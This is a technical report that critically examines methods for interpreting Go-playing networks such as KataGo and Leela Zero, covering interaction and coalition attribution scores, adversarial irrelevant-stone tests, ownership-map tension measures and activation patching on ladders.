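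Large groups needn't be compact, either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes circular groups that usually spread over much of the board and confuse KataGo. Players see the stones in such a group as one unit, although some of them are far apart. Whether stones are close together is therefore a separate question from whether they belong to the same group, and we can't determine either from the order of an interaction.

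Zheng and colleagues have the same difficulty for another reason. If professionals choose ten stones from one area of the board, the analysis never includes distant stones, so every interaction among the ten is fairly local.

A better test would choose stones from several areas and compare the salient interactions with chance. Ten stones form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs are close neighbours, about a fifth of the salient two-stone interactions should join neighbours if distance makes no difference to the network. A share of four fifths would be good evidence that KataGo combines nearby stones, if it held across many positions and choices of stones. For interactions among more than two stones, one could compare the average distance between the stones with that in random sets of the same size and colours.

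Zhou and colleagues already had the position of every stone and the size of every interaction, but they don't report this comparison. They sorted the interactions only by order, then asked professional players to interpret the shapes.

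## Scoring groups of stones and asking professional players

Zhou and colleagues reduced the hundreds of salient interactions to something players could study by giving a single score to each combination of stones that several interactions share. For example, the interactions {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} all contain stones 1, 3 and 8. The researchers then asked professional Go players whether the scores made sense.

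Zhou and colleagues call these combinations coalitions. A coalition is any set of stones that an analyst scores as one unit. It can contain stones of both colours, and they needn't be connected or even close together.

### One score for several stones

A set of stones can reasonably be scored in more than one way. Zheng and colleagues, who devised the score used in the Go study, illustrate this with the word "raining", which a language model may receive as two pieces, "rain" and "-ing". An analyst can compute a Shapley value for each piece and add the two, or treat the whole word as one input and compute a single value. These methods generally give different totals for the word.

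The same thing happens in the earlier three-stone example, with two white stones $a$ and $b$ and a black stone $c$. The Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ add up to 2.033, but the pair has a Shapley value of 1.9 if the analyst always adds and removes the two stones together.

Zheng and colleagues don't try to remove this disagreement. They define the attribution of a coalition $T$ as

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\bigr]$$

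As with the Shapley value, each interaction is divided equally among its stones. A coalition's score is the sum of its stones' shares of the interactions that contain the whole coalition. For $a$ and $b$, this is the full pair interaction of 1.0 plus two thirds of the three-stone interaction of 0.8, for a total of 1.533.

The two Shapley values exceed this by 0.5, because they also include the 0.2 that $a$ adds alone and the 0.3 that $b$ adds alone. In general, the gap consists of the interactions that contain some of the coalition's stones but not all of them:

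$$\sum_{i\in T}\phi(i)-\varphi(T)=\sum_{\substack{S\cap T\neq\emptyset\\ S\cap T\neq T}}\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\bigr]$$

Zhou and colleagues print this equation with the sign of the gap reversed, which would give the pair an attribution of 2.533. This report uses the version that Zheng and colleagues prove. They also checked their formulas numerically on other networks and found errors below one millionth for coalitions of up to five inputs. Because the formulas hold for any network, this check only tests the code.

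There are now four possible answers to the question of how much $a$ and $b$ are worth:

| Way of scoring *a* and *b* | Value |
|---|---|
| Coalition attribution | 1.533 |
| Shapley value of the pair, added and removed together | 1.9 |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | 2.033 |
| Fall in White's score when both are removed from the full board | 2.3 |

A player who asks what a group is worth probably means something like the last of these, since it is roughly what White would lose if Black captured both stones. The coalition attribution leaves out whatever the stones contribute separately, so it can be small even for a group that decides the game.

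Attributions of different coalitions can't be added up either, because one interaction may count towards many of them. The coalition of all ten stones receives only the ten-stone interaction, which could be zero even if White is winning easily.

### The players' verdicts in 2023

With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues marked 50 coalitions (groups of stones) by hand and computed an attribution score for each. A positive score means that the coalition favours White. The main comparison covers 16 coalitions from four positions, and the players could see the scores when they commented.

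The players agreed with the network in three of the positions. In Game 1, adding white stone 1 to the coalition {2, 3, 8} or {2, 3, 7} lowers the score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stone 1 is a low-value move, and the players also thought white stones 1, 2 and 3 achieved little together.

In Game 2, the group {1, 5, 8} scores higher than {1, 2, 8}, which suggests that stone 5 is worth more than stone 2. The players explained that stone 5 protects White's other four stones and that stones 1 and 3 attack two black ones, while stone 2 does much less.

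In Game 3, the groups {1, 3, 8} and {2, 3, 8} both score higher than {1, 2, 3, 8}. The players said that once stones 1, 3 and 8 are in place, stone 2 is a wasted move for White.

Other scores puzzled them:

| Position | Coalition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Game 3 | {6, 7, 8} | +1.00 |
| Game 3 | {3, 6, 7} | -1.15 |
| Game 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | +1.34 |
| Game 4 | {1, 2, 3, 9} | -1.71 |

The scores for Game 4 are mathematically consistent, even though replacing one stone turns an advantage for White into a larger one for Black. Only interactions that contain all five stones count towards both scores, so the rest of each score comes from different interactions. For example, stones 1, 2 and 3 might make an eye with stone 4, while stone 9 might be a black stone that stops them from making one elsewhere. The players evidently saw nothing like this on the board.

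An appendix adds four more positions, all puzzling. In one, the players considered two black stones captured and White ahead, and couldn't understand the scores of two coalitions that each contained one of the captured stones. In another, a black stone was a low-value move, judging by the scores, but the players considered it valuable.

Zhou and colleagues report that many cases fitted human understanding and a few conflicted with it, but they don't say how many of the 50 coalitions fell into each group. The paper's text describes three cases of agreement and six that puzzled the players, although these may not be typical of the rest.

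The players also co-authored the study, so they had an interest in the result, and they were explaining scores they had already seen. In a complex position, a good player can often find a reason why a given stone is useful or wasteful. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, and designing the study may well have required expert players.

A blind test would be more convincing. Independent players could choose the less useful of two stones before seeing any scores. With 50 such choices, random guesses would match the scores about 25 times on average, and 33 or more times in less than 2% of tests.

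### A lower score doesn't mean a bad move

Two of the three cases of agreement depend on the same inference: if adding a white stone to a coalition lowers the attribution, the stone must be poor. But this doesn't follow from the definition. When stone $i$ joins coalition $T$, the attribution changes by

$$\varphi(T\cup\{i\})-\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T\cup\{i\}}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}\;-\;\sum_{\substack{S\supseteq T\\ i\notin S}}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,I(S)$$

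where $I(S)$ is the sum of the AND and OR effects of $S$. The larger coalition gains the new stone's share of every interaction that contains the whole coalition and the new stone. It loses everything that the old coalition achieved without the new stone, because those interactions no longer contain the whole coalition.

Suppose two white stones $a$ and $b$ add 1.5 to the score as a pair, and a third white stone $d$ interacts with nothing.

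| What *d* adds to White's score | Attribution of {*a*, *b*} | Attribution of {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| -2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The attribution falls to zero whether $d$ is White's best stone, has no effect or hurts White. In the top row, removing $d$ would hurt White more than removing either $a$ or $b$, but the researchers would infer that $d$ is a low-value move. Subtracting the average effect of the stone count doesn't solve this, because stones of the same colour can still differ in value.

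Zheng and colleagues prove the middle row as one of the score's basic properties. A coalition containing even one stone that never affects the score has an attribution of zero, although the coalition without that stone may have a nonzero attribution. The corresponding property in the 2023 preprint requires every stone in the coalition to have no effect. The stronger version makes it clearer that if adding a stone lowers the attribution, the drop can't measure that stone's value.

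A stone can lower the attribution even when it makes the coalition stronger. In the three-stone example, adding the black stone $c$ to $a$ and $b$ lowers the attribution from 1.533 to 0.8. But $c$ increases the interaction between the two white stones from 1.0 to 1.8, and removing it from the full board would leave White 0.4 worse off.

The same flaw could explain the black stone that the players thought valuable. Suppose a coalition has a score of -1.5, and a black stone that joins it is worth 2 to Black by itself but interacts with nothing. The score then rises to 0, which the researchers would take to mean that the black stone helps White. This may not have happened in that position, but it shows that the players could be right about the stone even if KataGo agrees with them.

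In game 3, the scores also give no reason to call stone 2 a wasted move but not stone 1. Adding stone 2 to {1, 3, 8} lowers the score, and so does adding stone 1 to {2, 3, 8}. The players must have had other reasons for singling out stone 2, so their explanation isn't based on the scores alone.

The comparison in Game 2 is fairer because both coalitions have three stones, but it covers only how well stones 5 and 2 work with stones 1 and 8, not what they contribute separately.

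Players also mean something different by "wasted move". They call a move wasted if a much better one was available, even if the stone does some good where it is. One could test this by moving stone 2 to KataGo's preferred point and comparing the two boards. KataGo played both sides of these games, so it chose every supposedly wasted move. A stone can lose its purpose later, for example after a sacrifice, but the program's win estimates before and after each move would show whether the move looked bad when it was played.

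### Measuring whether a coalition is a unit

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 version of the coalition paper adds three measures of whether a network treats a coalition as a unit. The measures compare the interactions that contain the whole coalition with those that contain only part of it.

The measure $R$ applies to a single stone $i$ in a coalition $T$. Its Shapley value has two parts: an equal share of the coalition's attribution, $U_i=\varphi(T)/|T|$, and a remainder $W_i$ from interactions that contain stone $i$ but not the whole coalition. Then

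$$R(i)=\frac{|U_i|}{|U_i|+|W_i|}$$

In the three-stone example, stone $a$ has a Shapley value of 0.967. The coalition $\{a, b\}$ accounts for 0.767 of that, so $R(a)$ is about 0.79.

$R$ can be misleading when effects cancel. Suppose a stone gets 0.5 through its coalition, and 3 and -3 from two interactions that contain only part of the coalition. The 3 and -3 cancel, so $R$ is 1, as if the stone had no effect outside the coalition. A stricter measure, $R'$, takes the absolute value of each effect before adding them up, and would be only about 0.08 here.

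The third measure, $Q$, ignores signs in the same way but covers the whole coalition:

$$Q(T)=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|\bigr)}{\displaystyle\sum_{S\cap T\neq\emptyset}\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|\bigr)}$$

$Q$ is 1 if every interaction that involves any stone in the coalition contains all of its stones, and 0 if none does. In the example, $Q$ is about 0.75 for the two white stones and 0.33 for the pair of $a$ and the black stone $c$.

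To test the measures against known answers, Zheng and colleagues wrote 20 functions made up of weighted AND interactions and trained networks to reproduce them. Some of the coalitions they tested always appeared whole in these interactions, some did only sometimes, and some never did.

| How the coalition appears in the true interactions | Average *R* | Average *R'* | Average *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
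| Always whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Sometimes whole | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Never whole | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

This is a proper test, because the measures could have failed to tell these cases apart. It shows that the measures can recover units from a network that has learned a sum of AND interactions, but not that KataGo's evaluation has that form.

The results for language networks are less clear. When BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, $Q$ was 0.743 for the phrase "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the film title "Blair Witch". Zheng and colleagues count the second phrase as an unfaithful coalition, though its $Q$ is far above the 0.013 of the bad coalitions in the toy functions. An average for ordinary neighbouring words would show whether 0.743 is unusually high. Zheng and colleagues also report higher values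 for meaningful parts of images, such as a horse's head, than for random regions.

A high $Q$ doesn't identify the boundaries of a unit. If eight stones matter only as a complete set, any two of them have a $Q$ of 1, because the network never uses one without the other. Larger coalitions also tend to have a lower $Q$, because fewer interactions contain all their stones, so comparisons should be between coalitions of the same size.

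The AND-OR split causes a more serious problem. As described earlier, two stones that each add 1 independently have two tied accounts. The pair's $Q$ is 0 under the account with two single-stone effects and 1 under the account with an AND and an OR interaction. The pair's attribution also rises from 0 to 2, although the Shapley values stay the same.

Despite these problems, $Q$ could directly test whether KataGo relies on local groups. Suppose the ten stones include two separate white chains of three stones each. Those six stones form 20 possible sets of three, two of which are the chains. If KataGo treats chains as units, these two sets should have the highest values. A random ranking would put them in the top two places once in 190 times. Zheng and colleagues do not report any of their three measures for Go.

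### Opening patterns and five hired players

Zheng and colleagues selected candidate coalitions for their 40-move Go positions in two ways. Professional players marked classical shapes among the ten chosen stones, and the researchers added the sets with the strongest interactions so that the candidates wouldn't depend entirely on human ideas.

They then hired five expert players to compare the coalitions with human intuition on many more boards. Of the 1,013 possible coalitions of at least two stones, 837 fall within their limit of six stones. Hiring players improves on using co-authors, but the paper doesn't state how many boards the five examined or how often they agreed with the scores or with each other. It also doesn't mention any decoy coalitions with random scores.

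Some of the coalitions from the network didn't fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge shapes by short-term tactics and a few moves of lookahead, while the value network learns long-term regularities from many more games. This is possible, since KataGo learns to predict the final result of a game. But strong players also think about the long term, for instance when they build a wall early because it may help in a fight fifty moves later.

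The paper's abstract lists Go among the experiments demonstrating "consistency with human intuition", while the appendix presents many of the patterns as going "beyond traditional human knowledge". Both could be true of different patterns. But if agreement with the players confirms the method and disagreement counts as a discovery, no verdict from the players could be evidence against the method.

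### Discovery, error or artefact

A score that puzzles professional players has at least three possible explanations. KataGo may have learned something about the shape that people have missed. Its value network may be wrong about the shape. Or the score may be an artifact of the scoring method and reveal little about Go or KataGo. Zhou and colleagues present the puzzling cases as new insights into the game, but they don't test the other two explanations.

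The third is a real possibility even in simple positions. Take the earlier group with three white stones, any two of which save it, where White's score is 3 if the group lives and 0 otherwise. There were three tied accounts of this situation, and they give these attributions to a pair of white stones that saves the group:

| Account | Attribution of the pair |
|---|---|
| AND only | 3 - 4 = -1 |
| OR only | 3 - 4 = -1 |
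| Mixed | -2 - 2 = -4 |

The pair looks good for Black in all three accounts because the three-stone corrections in each are negative and the pair receives two thirds of them. These scores would puzzle a player, even though the imaginary network evaluates the group perfectly and every white stone has a Shapley value of 1. Real scores such as -1.15 and -1.71 might have a similar cause.

One could check for such artefacts by repeating the minimisation from different starting values and with other trained versions of KataGo. A score that changes sign between runs wouldn't be worth showing to a player. It would also help to compare the coalition's attribution with the effect of removing all its stones at once, since this effect doesn't depend on how the score is split.

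If a score passes these checks, search can help determine whether the network is wrong. Suppose the value network gives White an extra 1.3 for a shape, but this advantage disappears once KataGo explores a few thousand continuations. The network probably overvalued the shape, and players would be right to distrust the score. If the advantage remains, and White also wins more often when KataGo plays many games from similar positions with the shape than without it, the players may have something to learn.

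Agreement between a score and a player's view needs similar checks. The two can match for the wrong reason, as may have happened with the supposedly wasted moves, and a network's evaluation of a shape can contain an error that human players also commonly make.

The five players hired by Zheng and colleagues said they had learned something new from the patterns. This is encouraging, because both studies aim to teach people, but it is hard to evaluate without a test. In one possible test, players would study a set of coalitions and then predict how KataGo evaluates new positions that contain the same shapes. If they learned from the coalitions, their predictions should improve more than those of players who studied the same boards with randomly assigned scores.

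## Adding stones instead of removing them

When a score puzzles professional players, the value network may be wrong about the position. Adding stones that make no difference to the game can reveal such mistakes, because a correct evaluation would stay the same. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games and searched for boards on which a Go program then made serious mistakes.

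### Checking that a stone is irrelevant

To decide whether an added stone matters, Lan and colleagues used KataGo with a strong network and 800 steps of search per position. Let $R(s)$ be this reference estimate of the chance that the player to move wins on board $s$. An altered board $s'$ counts as equivalent to the original if the same player is to move and

$$|R(s)-R(s')|\le 0.1$$

In the one-stone version, one side gets an extra stone and the turn doesn't change. In the two-stone version, each side gets one stone, and each stone must also pass the test by itself. This rules out pairs of useful stones whose effects happen to cancel.

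The reference search can go wrong too, since it relies on a network that the added stones may mislead. The researchers therefore give it a hint. They take the best move $a$ from the original board, play it on the altered board, and keep the higher of two estimates:

$$\max\{R(s'),\;1-R(s'+a)\}$$

The opponent is to move after $a$, so the player's own chance is 1 minus the opponent's.

They also add stones only in settled territory, where KataGo's ownership map is above 0.8 or below -0.8 on its scale from -1 to 1. People can usually see quickly that a stone there is a wasted move. This restriction barely affects the value results. When they lifted it for KataGo's network, the two-stone success rates for the value output stayed the same in all four sets of games they tried.

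"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to who wins. If White leads by 40 points, a stone that reduces that lead by 10 points can still pass the test. The test also allows large changes in the advantage score when one side is almost certain to win. For example, a fall in win probability from 99% to 90% passes, although it changes the score by 2.4.

### Wrong predictions and wrong moves

Lan and colleagues count errors in the predicted result separately from errors in the chosen move. If $q(s)$ is the tested program's estimate for the player to move, an added stone causes a wrong prediction when

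$$|q(s)-R(s)|\le 0.15\quad\text{and}\quad |q(s')-R(s')|\ge 0.5$$

The program must be roughly right about the original board and at least 50 percentage points off on the altered one, but its own estimate can change by less than 50 points between the two. For example, the reference might go from 60% to 70% while the program goes from 45% to 20%. This example meets every condition, and the program's estimate changes by 25 points, the smallest change possible. A 25-point change is always at least 1 in log-odds.

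For moves, a different choice by the program isn't enough, because a position may have several good moves. The program's choice on the original board must lose at most 15 points according to the reference search, and its choice on the altered board must lose at least 50. The original move must also still be good on the altered board, and the new move must be bad on the original one, so that a person can compare the two moves directly.

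The researchers tested KataGo, ELF OpenGo, the open-source program Leela Zero, and a program called CGI on 99 games between professionals, between programs, or between a professional and a program. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one error when the tested program used no search.

| Program | Wrong prediction, one stone | Wrong prediction, one or two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, one or two stones |
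|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

Adding up to two stones makes every program fail in over 90% of games. In 62% of games, the researchers could move the prediction of KataGo's network at least 90 points from the reference.

A game counts as a success if any one altered board produces an error, and each game offers about 600,000 boards to try. KataGo's network evaluated an average of 6,152 boards per game before the search ended, so adding irrelevant stones caused a 50-point error on only about one board in several thousand. For CGI, the average was 40 boards. Someone who can try thousands of boards can therefore fool either network easily.

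Search helps, though it takes a fair amount. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different numbers of search steps, or simulations, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself:

| Simulations | Games with a wrong prediction | Games with a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move in 58% of these games. In the results, however, 58% is the rate of wrong predictions, and the rate of losing moves is 68%. The sample is so small that the two rates differ by only two games (11 and 13).

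The abstract is also imprecise about the human check. Three amateur players looked at 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. After longer thought and discussion, they accepted the other 10% as well. The abstract gives 90% as the share of examples in which the program played an obviously inferior move, but the players judged the moves separately from the stones. They recognised every wrong move by a network without search as losing, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

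### Stones or the record of moves

The added stones change the move history as well as the board. Go networks receive information about recent moves, and Lan and colleagues enter the new stones as the latest moves of the game. The altered history may therefore affect a network's output.

This seems to have happened in the paper's main example. Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge. After the researchers add stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations instead saves four black stones by playing at E11. The added stones probably mattered because they replaced White's last real move, at E3, as the latest move in the record, although the example looks like a long-range effect because both stones are at least ten lines away from E1. If the record shows E3 as the latest move, even the network without search finds E1.

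To reduce the problem, the researchers averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the record that ended with different moves. Most of the weakness remained, with wrong moves appearing in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games with one added stone (down from 84%) and in 89% with up to two (down from 100%). The researchers don't report the same test for the value output, so it isn't clear how much of its error comes from the stones themselves.

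### Tests on newer networks

These results describe networks from 2022 or earlier. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included a small share of games that start from positions it is known to misjudge. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained opponents to beat the improved versions. One opponent won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Like most of the successful attacks in that study, its method relies on KataGo misjudging circular groups.

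Another opponent exploits a different weakness in a KataGo network from December 2023. The opponent steers the game so that KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This opponent won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, and a smaller share when KataGo searched more.

Playing a whole game against a trained opponent is a different test from adding an irrelevant stone, because the opponent has to reach the bad position by legal play. Tseng and colleagues didn't repeat the stone test, so we can't tell from their results how often newer networks would fail it. The results do show that extra training on known problem positions hadn't made KataGo reliable on related ones.

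Researchers can also build a position by hand that a program plays badly. An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* contains a board on which Black has several disconnected groups. Black can always win by following a simple rule: if White plays between two groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. When KataGo plays this position against itself, it loses as Black 40% of the time.

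### When a measured effect is a mistake

A stone can therefore change a network's prediction without mattering to the game. If masking a stone has a large effect, the network depends on that stone, but the dependence may be a mistake. A player who tries to explain the effect in terms of eyes and liberties may then be looking for a reason that doesn't exist. These errors can be large enough to matter for the KataGo study. Every wrong prediction Lan and colleagues count involves a change of at least 1 in log-odds, and the coalition scores that puzzled the professional players ranged from about -1.7 to 1.3.

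Lan and colleagues looked for the worst boards, so we don't know how much an irrelevant stone typically changes the advantage score. That baseline would help us interpret deletions. A deletion effect of 0.5 deserves an explanation if irrelevant stones usually change the score by 0.05, but not if they usually change it by 0.5. It would also help to know how far the added stones were from the part of the board that the network misjudged. If the network evaluated each local group separately, only stones near a group should change its evaluation of that group.

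A simpler baseline doesn't require a reference search. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses 200,000 chess positions without pawns or castling rights, where rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning, and measures the largest difference between Leela Chess Zero's evaluations of the different orientations. A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, so the spread of a network's eight scores for the same position would give a minimum error for any masking experiment.

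### Random stones and the ownership map

Cerioli and colleagues add stones for a different purpose, to find which parts of the board depend on each other. They place a stone for the side to move on a random empty point and record how KataGo's ownership map changes elsewhere. Areas that repeatedly change together count as linked.

They study how people play. Tension, their overall measure of how strongly the parts of a board are linked, was fairly stable in professional games from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise around 2008. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo beat a top professional, and has since stayed above its earlier level.

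The links join chains to each other and to contested zones, but they don't join zones directly to other zones. A contested zone is a connected area of at least two empty points with uncertain ownership, meaning ownership values between 0.05 and 0.75 for either player. The researchers split large areas where the values differ too much.

For each random stone, the shift $\Delta_i$ is the change in average ownership over the points of zone $i$ or, for a chain, over its liberties. The weight of the link between $i$ and $j$ is

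$$w(i,j)=e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\bigl|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\bigr|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

The first term is the distance decay described earlier. Here $d_{ij}$ is the smallest number of grid steps between $i$ and $j$, and $L_0=\sqrt{m/\pi}$, where $m$ is the number of legal moves. With 250 legal moves, $L_0$ is about 8.9, so neighbours keep 89% of their link and a pair ten steps apart keeps 33%. As the board fills, $L_0$ shrinks and links weaken faster with distance.

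The middle term multiplies the two shifts and averages the product over several random stones, usually five. If ownership around a chain rises by 0.2 whenever ownership in a zone falls by 0.2, the average product is -0.04 and the term is 0.04. If the shifts have the same sign as often as opposite signs, the products tend to cancel.

The last term depends on the type of link. Between two chains, each $E$ is 1 divided by the number of liberties, so chains close to capture get stronger links. Between a chain and a zone, the chain's $E$ is its number of liberties and the zone's is $n^2/19$, where $n$ is the number of points in the zone. These choices have a large influence on the result. Here are four links with the same average product of 0.04, on a board with 250 legal moves:

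| Link | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two chains with 4 liberties each | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Two chains with 4 liberties each | 10 | 0.0002 |
| A chain with 4 liberties and a 19-point zone | 1 | 0.016 |
| A chain with 4 liberties and a 19-point zone | 10 | 0.006 |

The link to the zone ten steps away is about 13 times as strong as the link to the neighbouring chain, although KataGo's map shifts equally in both cases. Cerioli and colleagues find that links between chains and zones account for most of the tension, but much of that result may come from the formula.

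The tension of a whole board is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all its link weights. Two chains with a single link of weight $w$ have a tension of $w$, while three chains that are all linked to each other with weight $w$ have a tension of $2w$.

### Shifts without a connection

Two areas can shift together without any tactical connection, because a random stone usually wastes a turn. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black chain in danger in one corner and a contested zone in the opposite corner. Black would save the chain, and White would then take the zone. If Black's stone lands on a useless point instead, White attacks the chain and Black takes the zone. Ownership around the chain might fall from 0.6 to -0.6, while ownership in the zone rises from -0.6 to 0.6. The product of the two changes is -1.44, which counts as a strong link even though the two areas only compete for the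 next move.

Most random stones would produce this same pair of shifts. The formula multiplies the raw shifts. Subtracting each area's average shift first, as in an ordinary covariance, would remove the part that all the stones have in common.

The main analyses use 100 search steps for the original board but only 10 for each board with an added stone. If KataGo's map looks different after a shallower search, that difference adds another common shift to every $\Delta_i$, wherever the stone is placed. Evaluating the original board with 10 steps as well would show how large this shift is.

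### What the robustness checks cover

Cerioli and colleagues ran several checks on 200 games that KataGo played against itself. They varied the amount of search but always searched the original board ten times as much as the altered ones, so the checks don't test the effect of that difference. Varying the number of random stones from 1 to 100 changed the average tension by only a few percent of its peak.

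Using KataGo's preferred move instead of a random one also made little difference. The researchers conclude that the measure reflects the structure of the board and doesn't depend on the quality of the added move. The result could also mean that distances, liberties and zone sizes largely determine the average tension, regardless of the ownership map. The comparison uses averages over many games, so the links on any single board could still differ a lot between the two methods.

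Looser or stricter definitions of a contested zone changed the level of tension, but tension still rose and fell at about the same stages of the game. Multiplying $L_0$ by factors from 0.25 to 5 had the same effect, except that tension declined more slowly in the endgame with longer links. At a factor of 5, a pair ten steps apart keeps about 80% of its link on a board with 250 legal moves. The timing of the peak therefore doesn't depend on a strong distance penalty.

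The cross-check with Leela Zero is narrower. Leela Zero doesn't produce an ownership map, so the researchers had it play 200 continuations from each of 50 positions and averaged the final ownership of each point. On empty points, the correlation with KataGo's map was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and the average difference was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35. Random values would differ by about 0.67, but that is a very weak baseline. A fairer baseline would be a map that gave each empty point to the colour of the nearest stone.

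This check covers only the original boards. Two programs can agree about who owns a corner but disagree about what happens there after a random stone is added on the other side of the board. The links depend on those changes, and the researchers didn't compare them between programs.

The links also don't describe the value network's initial evaluation, because the method includes search and uses ownership instead of the chance of winning. Ownership can shift a lot in a game that is already decided. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in win rate from move to move explained on average only about 2% of the variation in changes in tension.

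The links can't show whether KataGo's judgements are local, because they have the distance decay built in, but the averaged products might, since they contain no distances. Cerioli and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could subtract the average shifts, leave out the distance term and plot the remaining products against distance. If nearby pairs still had much larger products than distant ones, that would be evidence that KataGo's ownership map after a short search is local.

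## Ladders, life-and-death problems and circular groups

Some Go positions have a known correct answer, either because the moves are almost forced or because a computer has proved the result. In these positions we also know which stones the answer depends on, so we can compare them with the stones a network depends on.

### How one distant stone decides a ladder

In a ladder, Black reduces a white chain to one liberty. White extends the chain, which gives it two liberties, and Black fills one of them. This repeats one step further along a diagonal each time. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, White's next extension no longer gains a second liberty, and Black captures the whole chain. But if another white stone, called a ladder breaker, is in the ladder's path, the chain connects to it and escapes. A failed ladder usually leaves Black much worse off, because the black stones along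 the path have many weaknesses.

A ladder creates a real interaction between stones that are far apart. Suppose a black stone *a* makes a ladder against a white chain possible, and a white breaker *b* is fifteen lines away. White scores 1 if the chain is safe and -2 if Black can capture it, which Black can do only when *a* is present and *b* is absent. Three of the four masked boards therefore score 1 and the other scores -2, which gives an AND interaction of 1 - (-2) - 1 + 1 = 3. A perfect evaluator would show the same interaction, so a network that judged each group only by its immediate surroundings would get ladders wrong.

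However, in KataGo this interaction wouldn't show that the network itself had connected the two stones. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a hand-written routine works out ladders and includes the result in the network's input. Removing the breaker can therefore change the input at the other end of the board. Another routine counts liberties, so some of the interactions within a chain could also come from the input.

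### Inside Leela Zero

Leela Zero's network receives only the stones from the last eight board positions and whose turn it is, which is why Du (2023) chose it for a study of ladders, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each showing the start of a ladder with Black, the attacker, to move. Only one board in each pair had a white breaker. Du looked up the probability that the policy output gave to the move that continues the ladder. The geometric mean was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (mean logarithms of -0.925 and -3.375). Du used only two starting lengths because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders.

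Masking the ladder breaker shows that the network responds to a stone some distance away. A stricter experiment would move the breaker just off the ladder's path instead of removing it, so that both boards had the same number of stones.

Du then went inside the network, using a technique called activation patching. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each of which is a block of two convolutions. Each layer has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of these internal numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of the ladder move, the effect of the replacement is

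$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means the replaced numbers made no difference, and 100% means they account for the whole difference between the two boards.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. For a ladder with the average probabilities above, that would cut the probability of the move from 39.7% to about 6%. Replacing the next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

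This channel's early position is informative because information can travel at most two points per layer. In Du's example, the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and the network judges the ladder almost as soon as this is possible. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics and doesn't play them out internally. A few other channels seemed to play out the ladder, but they had no causal role in the judgement. Without the patching test, a picture of those channels could easily have supported the wrong explanation, a problem Atrey and colleagues found with saliency maps.

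But five layers can carry information a distance of only about ten points. If the breaker is fifteen lines away, its influence must reach the ladder move in a later layer, so the early answer can't fully explain the longest ladders.

### What remained unexplained

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the policy output changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. It seems to record whether a white stone stands in a certain direction, and some other part of the network must detect the ladder. Du didn't find out how the network does this.

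The origin of channel 118 is also mostly unexplained. Du identified 154 layer-channel pairs that help to form it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the total ladder effect, or about 40% of what channel 118 accounts for. In the later layers, the information spreads over so many channels that Du gave up mapping its full route to the output.

The detailed results cover ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The network had to learn the other three diagonal directions separately, and two of Du's collaborators found a similar early channel for each.

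### What internal evidence adds

Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish two networks that give the same answers by different methods. One might check whether any white stone lies on the diagonal, while the other plays out the ladder move by move. An analyst could build boards on which the two methods disagree, such as one where a stone on the diagonal doesn't help White, but would first have to think of both methods. With patching, the analyst can find the relevant part of the network without guessing the method, and the location of that part can then rule out some methods.

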